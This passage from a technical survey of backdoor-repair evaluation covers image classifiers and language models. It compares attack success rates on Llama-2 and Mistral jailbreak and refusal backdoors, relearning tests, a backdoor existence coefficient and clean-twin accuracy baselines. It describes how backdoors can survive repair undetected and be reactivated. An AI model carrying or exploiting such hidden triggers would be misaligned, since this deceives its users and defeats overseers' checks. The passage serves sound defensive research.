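| Llama-2-7B-Chat | fixed insult | 1.5% | 65.0% |
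| Llama-2-7B-Chat | jailbreak | 26.3% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | fixed refusal | 0.3% | 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | fixed insult | 1.1% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | jailbreak | 83.2% | 89.8% |

A repair that returned Mistral exactly to its original state would leave a jailbreak ASR of about 83%. But the original model may not be the right comparison, because the attack also trained Mistral to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger. This made the backdoored model more cautious than the original, and it complied with 57.9% of harmful requests without the trigger. Adding the trigger raises that rate by about 32 points, to a level only 7 points above the original model's.

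The same benchmark shows how much the verdict on a defense depends on the behavior. These are averages over five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Defense | ASR left, fixed refusal | ASR left, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Higher or lower sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The 84.2% comes from the benchmark's main attack results. Its table of defenses gives a baseline of 96.1%, which makes every method look at least slightly useful against jailbreaks. But the five numbers behind that average are identical to the results for a different attack, on sentiment classification, so they are probably a copying error. The paper's text also says that some defenses raised the jailbreak ASR, which is true only relative to the 84.2% baseline. Of these defenses, only CleanGen lowered the ASR below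 that baseline.

Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to remove because its output is always the same, while jailbreak responses vary. But fixed outputs are not always easy to remove. Kim and colleagues tested a repair that fine-tunes the model on 100 general instructions with the trigger inserted and the normal response kept. On Gemma, it left an ASR of at most 0.5% for each of four insult and refusal backdoors, but 84.0% and 91.5% for the two that planted an API key in code. The average over all six, 29.4%, is not close to the ASR of any of them. The code backdoors were active only on coding requests, which may be why fine-tuning on general instructions barely affected them.

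### MMLU as a stand-in for clean accuracy

Free text has no single correct label from which to compute clean accuracy, so many papers instead use MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and computer science. Evaluators usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, so the model does not have to write a response.

MMLU can reveal when a repair destroys a model's knowledge. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 46% before any attack and averaged 33% after the strongest negative attack followed by CROW. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about three-fifths of its margin over guessing. With CleanGen, every individual result stayed between 44% and 48%.

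MMLU does not measure whether the model still answers ordinary requests. A model that has begun to refuse harmless requests can still give the highest probability to the right letter. In the reproduction described above, Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts got worse once the researcher had ablated two heads, and the model began to refuse some harmless requests. The exact-match ASR did not start to fall until the researcher had ablated four.

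MMLU also doesn't measure changes in safety. Kim and colleagues tested a version of their edit that deleted the backdoor's direction without protecting the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Average performance on five benchmarks, including MMLU, fell by only 0.26%, but the share of harmful responses to 749 harmful prompts rose by 14 points. Their full method, which protects refusals, limited the rise to about 6 points.

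Comparing a model's safety before and after backdoor removal requires a sound baseline. One study found that the benchmark's original refusal data taught models to give the backdoor's fixed refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. Removing such a backdoor also removes those refusals, so the repair appears to make the model less safe. The study added training examples to separate the backdoor's refusals from the model's own.

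Some evaluators have a judge score open-ended answers instead. Iwahana and colleagues use MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and GPT-4o rates each response's helpfulness from 0 to 10, so a refusal should lower the score. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in masked words, uses one judge for both attack success and usefulness. After the repair, mean ASR fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while mean usefulness went from 3.57 to 3.56. The usefulness average combines gains and losses, including a rise from 3.88 to 4.14 in one setting and a fall from 2.84 to 2.76 in another.

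Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text, has a different weakness, which is that it can miss incoherence in the model's output. Li and colleagues used it to check quality after each defense, including the one that only changes the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The best setting against refusal backdoors was 3.0, the highest they tried. Text sampled at that temperature is usually incoherent, and incoherent text rarely contains a refusal phrase, which may explain much of the drop in ASR to 18.1%. Perplexity was exactly the same as with no defense, presumably because they computed it from the model's unchanged probabilities and not from the text it produced.

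## Checking whether the backdoor is gone or only quiet

A near-zero attack success rate (ASR) shows that the original trigger no longer works on a repaired model, but not that the model has lost what it learned from the poisoned data. Suppose the early layers of a backdoored classifier detect a white square, and the last layer turns that signal into the label "airplane". A repair that cuts the connection in the last layer but leaves the detector in place only suppresses the backdoor. Erasure would mean that the trigger is no closer to working on the repaired model than on a model that never saw it.

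*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score based on outputs alone can distinguish a backdoor that is gone from one that is only quiet. For any model that passes the output tests, we can build a second model by adding the backdoored model's internal features to a hidden layer and connecting them to the output with weights of zero. The second model gives the same output as the first for every input, so it gets the same score on every output test. But it still contains all the backdoor features, and a little further training could change the zero weights. Testing more triggers, as in the NAD example in the first section, can reveal a surviving backdoor but cannot rule one out.

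Claims of erasure therefore depend on how the researchers checked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defense that trains a second, harmless backdoor into a language-model agent to displace the first. The paper counts the first backdoor as erased in 56 of 100 cases, but it judges this from the agents' behavior, so some of those 56 backdoors may only be suppressed. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that models with a low attack success rate (ASR) were still much easier to steer toward the attacker's target than clean models, even though four detectors missed them.

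### The relearning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) test for a leftover backdoor by trying to teach it to the model again. They train the repaired model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, or 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Nearly all of these images are clean; on CIFAR-10, one to ten of them carry the trigger and the attacker's label, depending on the attack. They measure the ASR before and after this training and repeat the test on a clean model for comparison.

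In a second control, called exact purification, the defender knows the true trigger and fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered images with their correct labels. Real defenders can rarely do this, but it gives an idea of how a thoroughly repaired model behaves.

The table shows the ASR before and after relearning for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and the label-consistent attack leaves the poisoned images correctly labeled. FST is a repair method that fine-tunes the model while pushing its last-layer weights away from their backdoored values.

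| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |

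Before relearning, nearly all of these models would pass the usual 5% cut-off, and the FST model is hard to distinguish from a clean one. After relearning, the models repaired with the three ordinary methods score far above both controls.

The pattern held across three networks on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Models purified with ANP and FST regained about 82% and 85% ASR on average. Clean models never exceeded about 8%, and exactly purified models never exceeded about 6%.

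Some individual results differ sharply from the averages. With 1% of the data poisoned, ANP's ASR on Blended was only 0.8% after relearning, lower than the clean model's 2.8%. I-BAU's ASR on BadNets rose back to 100% with ResNet-18 but only to 17.9% with ResNet-50.

The result depends heavily on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets on CIFAR-10 because ten would have raised a clean model's ASR significantly. With too many, every model learns the backdoor, so the test can't distinguish a clean model from one with a residue. Even a model with a large residue might pass if the number is too small. The result is therefore meaningful only when compared with a clean model's score after the same amount of training on the same number of triggered images.

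### Residue or faster learning

Fast relearning could also happen because repair changes a model's weights in a way that makes it learn any new trigger quickly. Comparison with a clean model does not rule this out, because the clean model has gone through neither the attack nor the repair. Models repaired by exact purification are a better control because they went through both and still relearned slowly, but exact purification is a different repair from the ones under test.

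A more direct check is to teach the same repaired model a trigger it has never seen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. They repaired each model by removing the directions in its activations that separated known poisoned images from clean ones, either at the last layer or at a middle layer. They then trained the models on batches of 120 clean and 8 triggered images and measured the ASR after each of the first few steps. These are the results for BadNets, averaged over five training runs, with 10% of the poisoned images known to the defender:

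| Model | Original trigger: before | After 1 step | After 5 steps | New patch: after 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Backdoored, no repair | 94% | 94% | 94% | 2% | 60% |
| Last-layer repair | 40% | 97% | 99% | 2% | 74% |
| Middle-layer repair | 1% | 3% | 98% | 1% | 6% |

The faster-learning explanation is partly right. After five steps, a new patch triggered the target class 60% of the time in the unrepaired backdoored model, against 5% in the clean model. Perhaps the backdoored model had already learned to associate small patches in general with that class. An evaluator who saw only that the original trigger returned quickly could mistake some of this general effect for evidence that the model had retained that trigger.

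Five steps after the middle-layer repair, the original trigger worked 98% of the time and the new one only 6% of the time, about the same as in a clean model. The repair must have left something specific to the original trigger, because a model that learned all triggers quickly would have learned the new one too.

The control trigger has to be one that the backdoored model doesn't already respond to. The researchers had to replace their first choices because the models did respond to them. A second noise image, which the attack had never used, set off the Blended backdoor on 99.9% of images.

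Training length matters as much as the number of triggered images. For the Blended attack, the clean model reached 88% after five steps, so a test of that length could not have shown whether any of the backdoor remained in a repaired model. After one step, the model with the last-layer repair was at 100% and the clean model was at 1%.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or skills from trained models, also supports the residue explanation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took language models that had supposedly unlearned a skill and trained randomly initialized models to imitate them. The copies behaved the same way but relearned the skill much more slowly, so the original models probably relearned it faster because of something left in their weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which forgotten content came back after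 fine-tuning on unrelated text. New learning cannot easily explain that, because the text did not contain the content.

### Slow relearning can also mislead

A model that relearns a backdoor slowly may still contain it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SalUn, which selects the weights most involved in the known poisoned images and trains them to give those images random wrong labels. For the WaNet attack, the ASR after five relearning steps was 6%, compared with 8% for a clean model, so SalUn would have passed the relearning test.

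They then froze the repaired model's internal features and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned training set. This brought the ASR to 80%, while the same procedure on a clean model gave 2%. The repaired model's features still encoded the trigger, although ordinary training was slow to use them. SalUn may have pushed the model so far from predicting the target class that training first had to reverse this.

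Training a new last layer needs a clean model as a control, just as relearning does. For the Blended attack, it gave an ASR of 100% on the features of the model treated with SalUn, but also 58% on those of a clean model. Much of the 100% therefore reflects how easy the pattern is to pick out even without a backdoor.

A repaired model can even relearn more slowly than a clean one. In *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits recovered less than a model retrained without the forgotten data, while every one trained on photographs of faces recovered more. A defender may welcome slower relearning than the control, but it suggests that the method added resistance rather than returning the model to a clean state.

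### A second laboratory's results

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran the relearning test on ten attacks and confirmed the main finding. On CIFAR-10, SAU left an average ASR of 10.8%, which rose to 77.7% after relearning. For ANP the average rose from 17.1% to 51.4%.

The results for individual repairs agree much less well. Both groups tested BadNets on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

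| Repair | ASR after relearning, Min and colleagues | ASR after relearning, Zhu, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 100% | 3.6% |
| PAM | 3.9% | 58.1% |

Min and colleagues designed the PAM repair to pass this test. They had found that when they mixed the weights of a backdoored model and a repaired one, the ASR climbed above 20% once more than half of the mix came from the backdoored model if the repair was an ordinary one, but stayed low until that share exceeded 80% if it was exact purification. PAM therefore pushes the weights further from the backdoored model, and in their experiments it worked nearly as well as exact purification.

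The two studies may disagree about ANP because they applied it at different strengths. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points in the first study and by nearly 4 points in the second, so the second group probably pruned more. A good result on the relearning test applies to a particular repaired model and may not hold for the same method with other settings.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also tested exact purification, which fine-tunes the model with the true trigger and correct labels. After relearning, the ASR averaged 10.0%, but it reached 70.8% for Refool, an attack that uses fake reflections as triggers, and 26.1% for SSBA. Either exact purification does not always erase the backdoor, or some triggers are easy to learn from scratch. A clean model's score on the same trigger would show which, so an exactly purified model is not a safe substitute for the clean control.

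### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, look for a residue without any retraining. Their backdoor existence coefficient measures how much a repaired model's internal response to triggered images still resembles that of the backdoored model. The calculation has three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose activation changes most when the trigger is added.
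2. Run triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models, and compare the activations of those neurons. The comparison uses centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the images in the same way.
3. Rescale the similarity in each layer and average over the N layers.

With A for the backdoored model, D for the repaired (defended) one, C for the clean one and S for the similarity in a layer, the formula is

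coefficient = (1/N) × Σ [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)]

S(A, A) is 1 because it compares the backdoored model with itself. Every fraction is 1 if D is replaced with the backdoored model and 0 if it is replaced with the clean model. This normalization is needed because a clean model also resembles the backdoored one to some degree, since both have learned to recognize the same airplanes and cats.

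Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the coefficient stayed high after several repairs that had brought the ASR close to zero. FST had a notably high coefficient, while SAU, I-BAU and a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM had relatively low ones. They also showed that an attacker can often reactivate the backdoor in a repaired model by slightly altering the original trigger. For most attacks, the success of reactivation correlated strongly with the coefficient.

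That correlation is limited evidence because the comparison covered only six repairs, and average reactivation success was between 85% and 98% for all of them, which leaves little variation to explain. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure also succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean models, compared with 93.9% on repaired ones, so most of the success there did not depend on a backdoor. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 39.8% for clean models and 71.0% for repaired ones.

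### Problems with the coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu describe the coefficient as lying between 0 and 1, but it can be negative. This happens when the repaired model resembles the backdoored one less than the clean model does. Layers in which the clean and backdoored models are almost identical can have a very large effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. Here is an invented example with three layers:

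| Layer | Similarity of clean model to backdoored | Similarity of repaired model to backdoored | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.98 | 0.95 | −1.50 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The middle and late layers have kept half or more of the excess similarity, but a tiny difference in the early layer cancels this out and brings the average to −0.13, which suggests that nothing is left of the backdoor. Reporting the value for each layer would avoid the problem.

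Zhu, Wei and colleagues got negative values for the coefficient, so they passed it through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, so a clean model would score 0.5, and a score near zero would mean that the repaired model is further from the backdoored one than a clean model is. They instead read scores near zero as a sign that the repaired model is close to a clean one. Some of their scores are as high as 0.85, which the original formula followed by a plain sigmoid cannot produce, so they must also have rescaled the values in some other way. Their scores can be used to rank repairs within the paper but are not comparable with the 2024 coefficients.

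Even when used only for ranking, the scores agree poorly with the relearning results in the same paper. BI-BAU is the group's own repair method, shown here in the version that does not require the target class as input.

| Repair | BadNets: coefficient after sigmoid | BadNets: ASR after relearning | WaNet: coefficient after sigmoid | WaNet: ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.6% | 0.58 | 6.9% |
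| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 88.6% | 0.22 | 97.7% |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6% | 0.18 | 12.8% |

On WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU have nearly the same coefficient, but the model repaired with SAU relearned the backdoor almost completely, while the one repaired with BI-BAU hardly did. Models repaired with ANP have by far the highest coefficients but relearned the least. Zhu, Wei and colleagues present the two measures as complementary evidence for BI-BAU, which does well on both, but the measures conflict for the other repairs.

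One reason may be that the measures capture different things. Pruning can remove a few neurons that the backdoor needs while leaving most of a layer's activations alone, which would give a high coefficient and slow relearning. SAU changes the activations a lot, but perhaps in a way that a few training steps can reverse. If an evaluator can run only one measure, relearning is the better choice because it shows the backdoor working again. The coefficient shows only a resemblance, and it is unclear how much resemblance matters.

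### What the tests require

Both measures require the true trigger and a clean reference model, preferably several clean models trained with the same recipe and different seeds. The coefficient also requires the original backdoored model and access to the internal activations of the clean, backdoored and repaired models. Researchers who planted the backdoor have all of this. Someone who downloaded a suspicious model usually has neither the trigger nor a clean counterpart, so they can mainly use published results from these tests to choose a repair method.

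Reconstructing the trigger from the model only partly solves the problem. BTI-DBF repairs models with reconstructed triggers, and in experiments by Min and colleagues, the repaired models' ASR on BadNets returned to 100% after relearning. Fine-tuning with the real trigger instead kept ASR at 1.1%. The reconstruction had evidently missed part of the backdoor, and a relearning test based on it could miss the same part.

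A residue of the backdoor matters most if the owner will fine-tune the model on data that an attacker can influence. Even then, the added risk may be modest. Five triggered images restored BadNets in a repaired model, but a clean model began to learn it from only ten, and an attacker who can insert five images can probably insert ten.

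## Measuring what a repair costs on clean inputs

Researchers usually measure the cost of a repair by subtracting the model's clean accuracy after the repair from its clean accuracy before it:

reported cost = clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after

If a backdoored model classifies 92% of ordinary test images correctly and the repaired one classifies 90.5% correctly, the reported drop in accuracy is 1.5 percentage points. A negative drop means that accuracy rose after the repair.

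A repair can lower the accuracy even of a model that has no backdoor, so the drop in accuracy on clean inputs doesn't measure only the effect of removing the backdoor. The drop also depends on how well the attacker trained the model, and a small average drop can include a very large one in a single class.

### Running the same repair on a clean twin

To find out what a repair does to any model, an evaluator has to run it on a model without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend that every defense paper report clean accuracy after repairing such a model. Xu and colleagues read six papers that introduced well-known repairs or the benchmark that scores them, and found that none had measured the loss of accuracy on a clean model.

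They therefore ran each repair on both a backdoored model and its clean twin. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images among 50,000, and the researchers kept only twins with an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. These are the averages for SAU on eleven pairs of CIFAR-10 models, with BadNets as the attack:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SAU | Loss |
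|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 91.64% | 90.25% | 1.39 points |
| Clean twin | 93.71% | 91.01% | 2.70 points |

SAU lowered clean accuracy by 1.39 points on the backdoored model (first row) and by almost twice as much on a model that had no backdoor. A conventional evaluation has only the first row, which suggests that removing the backdoor caused the drop.

Xu and colleagues call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of the container that a scale subtracts. It splits the reported cost into two parts:

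reported cost = twin's loss + remainder

For SAU, that is 1.39 = 2.70 + (−1.31). The other repairs in the same experiment split very differently:

| Repair | Reported cost (points) | Twin's loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
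| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points on twin models trained without poisoned images, which is within the margin of error of zero. Most of the accuracy loss reported for fine-tuning therefore occurs only when the model has a backdoor. Fine-pruning appears to raise accuracy slightly by the usual measure, but it lowered the twins' accuracy by about a point.

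A twin has almost no poisoned examples for ABL to set aside, so ABL unlearns clean ones instead, and the 33-point loss is better described as a failure than as a side effect of repair. The average for Neural Cleanse includes twins that lost nothing because it did not flag them and so left them unchanged.

For ANP, BackdoorBench picks the amount of pruning that gives the lowest ASR on the test set. A twin's ASR is already near zero, so the choice is close to random, and the twins' losses ranged from 0 to 8.84 points. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't use the ASR, as a real defender would have to, ANP's average loss on the twins rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

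The twin's loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has, so it is not a fixed property of a repair method.

### Why the remainder is not the price of removal

Subtracting the twin's accuracy loss from the backdoored model's can give a misleading estimate of the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. For SAU, it would imply that removal improved the model by 1.31 points, which is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that the backdoored models started about two points below their twins, because poisoning had already lowered their accuracy. If a repair brings both models to roughly the same level, the twin loses more.

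An evaluator could avoid the starting gap by comparing only the two repaired models. After SAU, the backdoored model was still 0.76 points below its twin, but that gap may be left over from the poisoning rather than caused by the repair. Averaged over the seven repairs other than ABL, the reported drop on clean inputs was 2.34 points, the remainder was 0.36 and the gap after repair was 2.42. Removal accounts for very little of the reported drop if an evaluator uses the remainder, but all of it if they use the gap after repair.

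Xu and colleagues tried to work out how much of the remainder comes from the starting gap alone. They made clean models that were worse than their twins and ran the same repairs on them. Since these models had no backdoor, any remainder had to come from the starting gap.

| How they weakened the clean model | Starting gap (points) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on 1% of the training images | 0.38 | −0.28 |
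| Wrong labels on 3% | 1.21 | −0.65 |
| Trained on 90% of the data | 0.38 | +0.01 |
| Trained on 75% of the data | 1.12 | +0.25 |

The two methods give results of opposite sign, although only the −0.65 is clearly different from zero. Fine-tuning on clean images can undo much of the damage from wrong labels, but it can't easily make up for missing training data. A correction for the starting gap therefore depends on whether the damage from poisoning is more like that from wrong labels or from missing data. On the BadNets models above, the uncorrected remainder is 15% of the reported drop in clean accuracy. It becomes 64% when corrected with the label-noise results and −3% when corrected with the data-shortage results.

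Xu and colleagues apply neither correction, which seems right, since both also require extrapolating to a larger gap on a different set of models. In their experiments, poisoned models behaved more like those trained on too little data, because the repairs did not close the gap. This is some evidence for the lower figure, but from only one dataset and one network. The twin's loss is more reliable because it is measured directly on a model with no backdoor to remove.

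### Under-trained models in the benchmark

Some repairs seem to make backdoored models more accurate on clean inputs. On BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, fine-tuning raises the clean accuracy of models attacked with WaNet, BPP or Input-Aware. Xu and colleagues traced these gains to the settings BackdoorBench uses to train those models.

Training normally starts with a fairly high learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and then lowers it so that the model can settle. By default, BackdoorBench lowers the rate smoothly over 100 epochs. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), it is set to lower the rate in steps, at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training ends after 100 epochs, so the rate never drops. The original code for these attacks lowers the rate at the same epochs but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened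 the training without moving the reductions earlier.

The models are therefore under-trained. Among public CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results with at most 5% of the data poisoned, these three attacks have the three lowest clean accuracies in 30 of 31 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate. Fine-tuning then provides some of the missing training.

To check that the schedule was responsible, and not something about the attacks, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They wrote down beforehand that they expected the sign of the twin's loss to reverse. These are the results for fine-tuning on the clean twins, averaged over eleven seeds:

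| Twin for | Learning rate | Before | After fine-tuning | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | falls (BackdoorBench setting) | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |
| BadNets | constant | 91.09% | 93.38% | −2.29 |
| WaNet | constant (BackdoorBench setting) | 91.50% | 93.49% | −1.99 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.18% | 93.67% | 0.51 |

Accuracy before fine-tuning varied by about three points, but afterward all four groups were within 0.3 points of each other. Fine-tuning brings these models to about 93.5% regardless of where they start, so the accuracy lost is roughly the starting accuracy minus 93.5%, which is a small loss for a well-trained model and a gain for an under-trained one.

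NAD and fine-pruning followed the same pattern. Across the three repairs and all four groups of twins, whether accuracy rose or fell matched the schedule in 131 of 132 cases. With BackdoorBench's settings, the three repairs also raised the accuracy of backdoored WaNet models by an average of about 3.1 points. When the learning rate fell during training, the average gain was 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error of zero.

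The reversal also appeared with the BPP attack, the CIFAR-100 dataset and the VGG19-BN network. Xu and colleagues also created the problem in BackdoorBox, another toolkit, whose WaNet run lasts 200 epochs and does lower the learning rate. When they cut the run to 100 epochs without moving the learning-rate steps, the twin started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning appeared to gain 6.10 points.

Some repairs do not bring models to a consistent accuracy. The accuracy of twins repaired with I-BAU varied by more than three points depending on the attack's settings, and fine-pruning did not return models to a single accuracy on CIFAR-100. Subtracting a fixed final accuracy from the starting accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the accuracy lost to these repairs.

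Fine-tuning makes an under-trained model more accurate, so the gains are real for someone who receives such a model. But it is a mistake to credit them to the removal of the backdoor, or to compare them with accuracy losses measured on properly trained models.

### Two claims that a repair improves accuracy

The under-trained models have affected published claims. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced TSBD, a repair that makes the model unlearn clean images, zeroes many of the weights that change most in the process, and then fine-tunes the model. They reported an average clean accuracy of 91.70% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, against 91.34% with no defense, and took this as a sign that TSBD removes backdoors "with the least cost".

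Their results for each attack give a different picture:

| Attack | No defense | After TSBD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.48% | 90.41% | +5.93 |
| Input-Aware | 90.67% | 93.06% | +2.39 |
| WaNet | 91.25% | 93.26% | +2.01 |
| BadNets | 91.32% | 90.72% | −0.60 |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 91.57% | −1.31 |
| Trojan | 93.42% | 91.76% | −1.66 |
| Blended | 93.47% | 91.61% | −1.86 |
| LF | 93.19% | 91.20% | −1.99 |

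TSBD lowered clean accuracy for five of the eight attacks, although the average across all eight was a gain of 0.36 points. Without WaNet and Input-Aware, whose models were under-trained, the average becomes a loss of 0.25 points. SIG's training schedule is normal, but the attack itself badly damages the model's clean accuracy. Without SIG as well, the average loss is 1.48 points.

Several other repairs in the same comparison also exceeded the "no defense" average, so exceeding it doesn't show that a repair preserves clean accuracy unusually well. Plain fine-tuning reached 92.13%, higher than TSBD, but left an average ASR of about 35%. On Tiny ImageNet, where the learning rate does fall once during the WaNet and Input-Aware runs, TSBD lowered clean accuracy by 2.07 points on the Input-Aware model and by 2.23 to 3.50 points on five others.

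Xu and colleagues ran the released TSBD code on WaNet models and their twins. TSBD raised the twins' accuracy by 1.11 points, 38% of its gain on the backdoored models. After the team corrected the learning-rate schedule, TSBD no longer improved the backdoored models' accuracy, and it lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.59 points.

They did the same with CGD, a defense that uses an image-and-text model called CLIP to separate poisoned training data from clean data. The CGD paper reports that the defense improved clean accuracy on WaNet by 3.4% over no defense. In the new runs, the twins gained 2.43 points, or 66% of the gain on the backdoored models. With the corrected schedule, the twins lost 0.41 points.

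These results contradict the claim that TSBD removes backdoors without lowering accuracy, but they don't show that TSBD or CGD fails to remove them. TSBD left an average ASR of 2.18% on CIFAR-10, by far the lowest in its comparison.

The problem also seems fairly limited in the literature. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defense against backdoors already in a model. Thirteen reused the benchmark's under-trained models without noting the problem, but only these two made a claim that clearly depended on those models when they said that repair did no harm on clean inputs. One person did all the reading, so the count could be off by a few. The defense effectiveness rating (DER), a composite score, can also hide the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero.

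### Rankings and decisions

Rankings of repairs within one attack are still fair when the backdoored models are under-trained. Every repair starts from the same backdoored model, so a low start shifts each measured drop in clean performance by the same amount. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ratings of eight repairs using a well-trained twin as the reference, none of the 28 pairs changed order. The starting point does matter when comparing drops across attacks, averaging over attacks, or claiming that a repair is better than no defense.

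Ranking repairs by the twin's loss is a different matter, because it answers a different question. The reported cost applies to a model that certainly has a backdoor, and the twin's loss applies to one that certainly does not. If the owner thinks that the model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost is

expected cost = (1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost

On the BadNets models above, NAD cost the twins 0.33 points and the backdoored models 2.10. Fine-pruning cost the twins 1.05 points and raised the backdoored models by 0.22. The choice between them then depends on p:

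| Chance of a backdoor | Expected cost of NAD | Expected cost of fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 points | 0.92 points |
| 24% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 0.42 |

Someone who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution would lose less accuracy with NAD, while someone who has strong evidence of a backdoor would lose less with fine-pruning. This comparison considers only accuracy, and both methods removed the backdoor in all eleven models. Xu and colleagues looked for such reversals only after their planned ranking test failed. They found four on BadNets, and none held up statistically on WaNet or Blended.

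### When there is no exact twin

Training an exact twin requires knowing which training examples the attacker changed, so Xu and colleagues tested whether any clean model with the same network and training recipe could replace the twin. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, using a different clean model changed the estimate by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. The substitute is accurate enough to detect a two-point effect from under-training, but not to confirm a loss of 0.13 points.

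The average error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, ANP, I-BAU and ABL, because these methods give quite different results from one clean model to the next. An evaluator can check for this variation by repairing two or three clean models first. If their losses differ by more than the effect being measured, the only remedy is averaging over more models.

In an exploratory test on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning and pruning lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by about 11.5 points on backdoored models and 10 points on clean twins. Nobody would use these settings in practice, so the size of the drops matters less than the fact that the clean twins lost almost as much as the backdoored models.

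Xu and colleagues also tested Fine-mixing, a published repair that averages the backdoored weights with those of the original pre-trained model and then fine-tunes the result on clean examples. They ran it three times, each with a random selection of 2,000 clean examples. It removed the backdoor every time, but performance on clean inputs rose by 0.45 points in the first run, fell by 8.60 in the second and rose by 0.70 in the third. A single run could therefore have shown either a small improvement or a severe loss.

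### Losses that the average hides

Even when the reference is sound, overall accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure the loss separately for each class:

class-wise loss = max(0, accuracy on the class before − accuracy on the class after)

A class that improves has a loss of zero, so gains elsewhere can't cancel it out. With 100 classes, this gives 100 numbers per repair, which Song and colleagues summarize in two ways:

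- Worst-class loss is the largest class-wise loss.
- Tail loss is the average over the 20% of classes with the largest losses. That means 2 classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100.

A repair that lowers one class's accuracy by 30 points has the same worst-class loss as a repair that lowers four classes by 30, 28, 26 and 24 points. On CIFAR-100, if no other class loses accuracy, the tail loss is 1.5 points for the first repair and 5.4 for the second.

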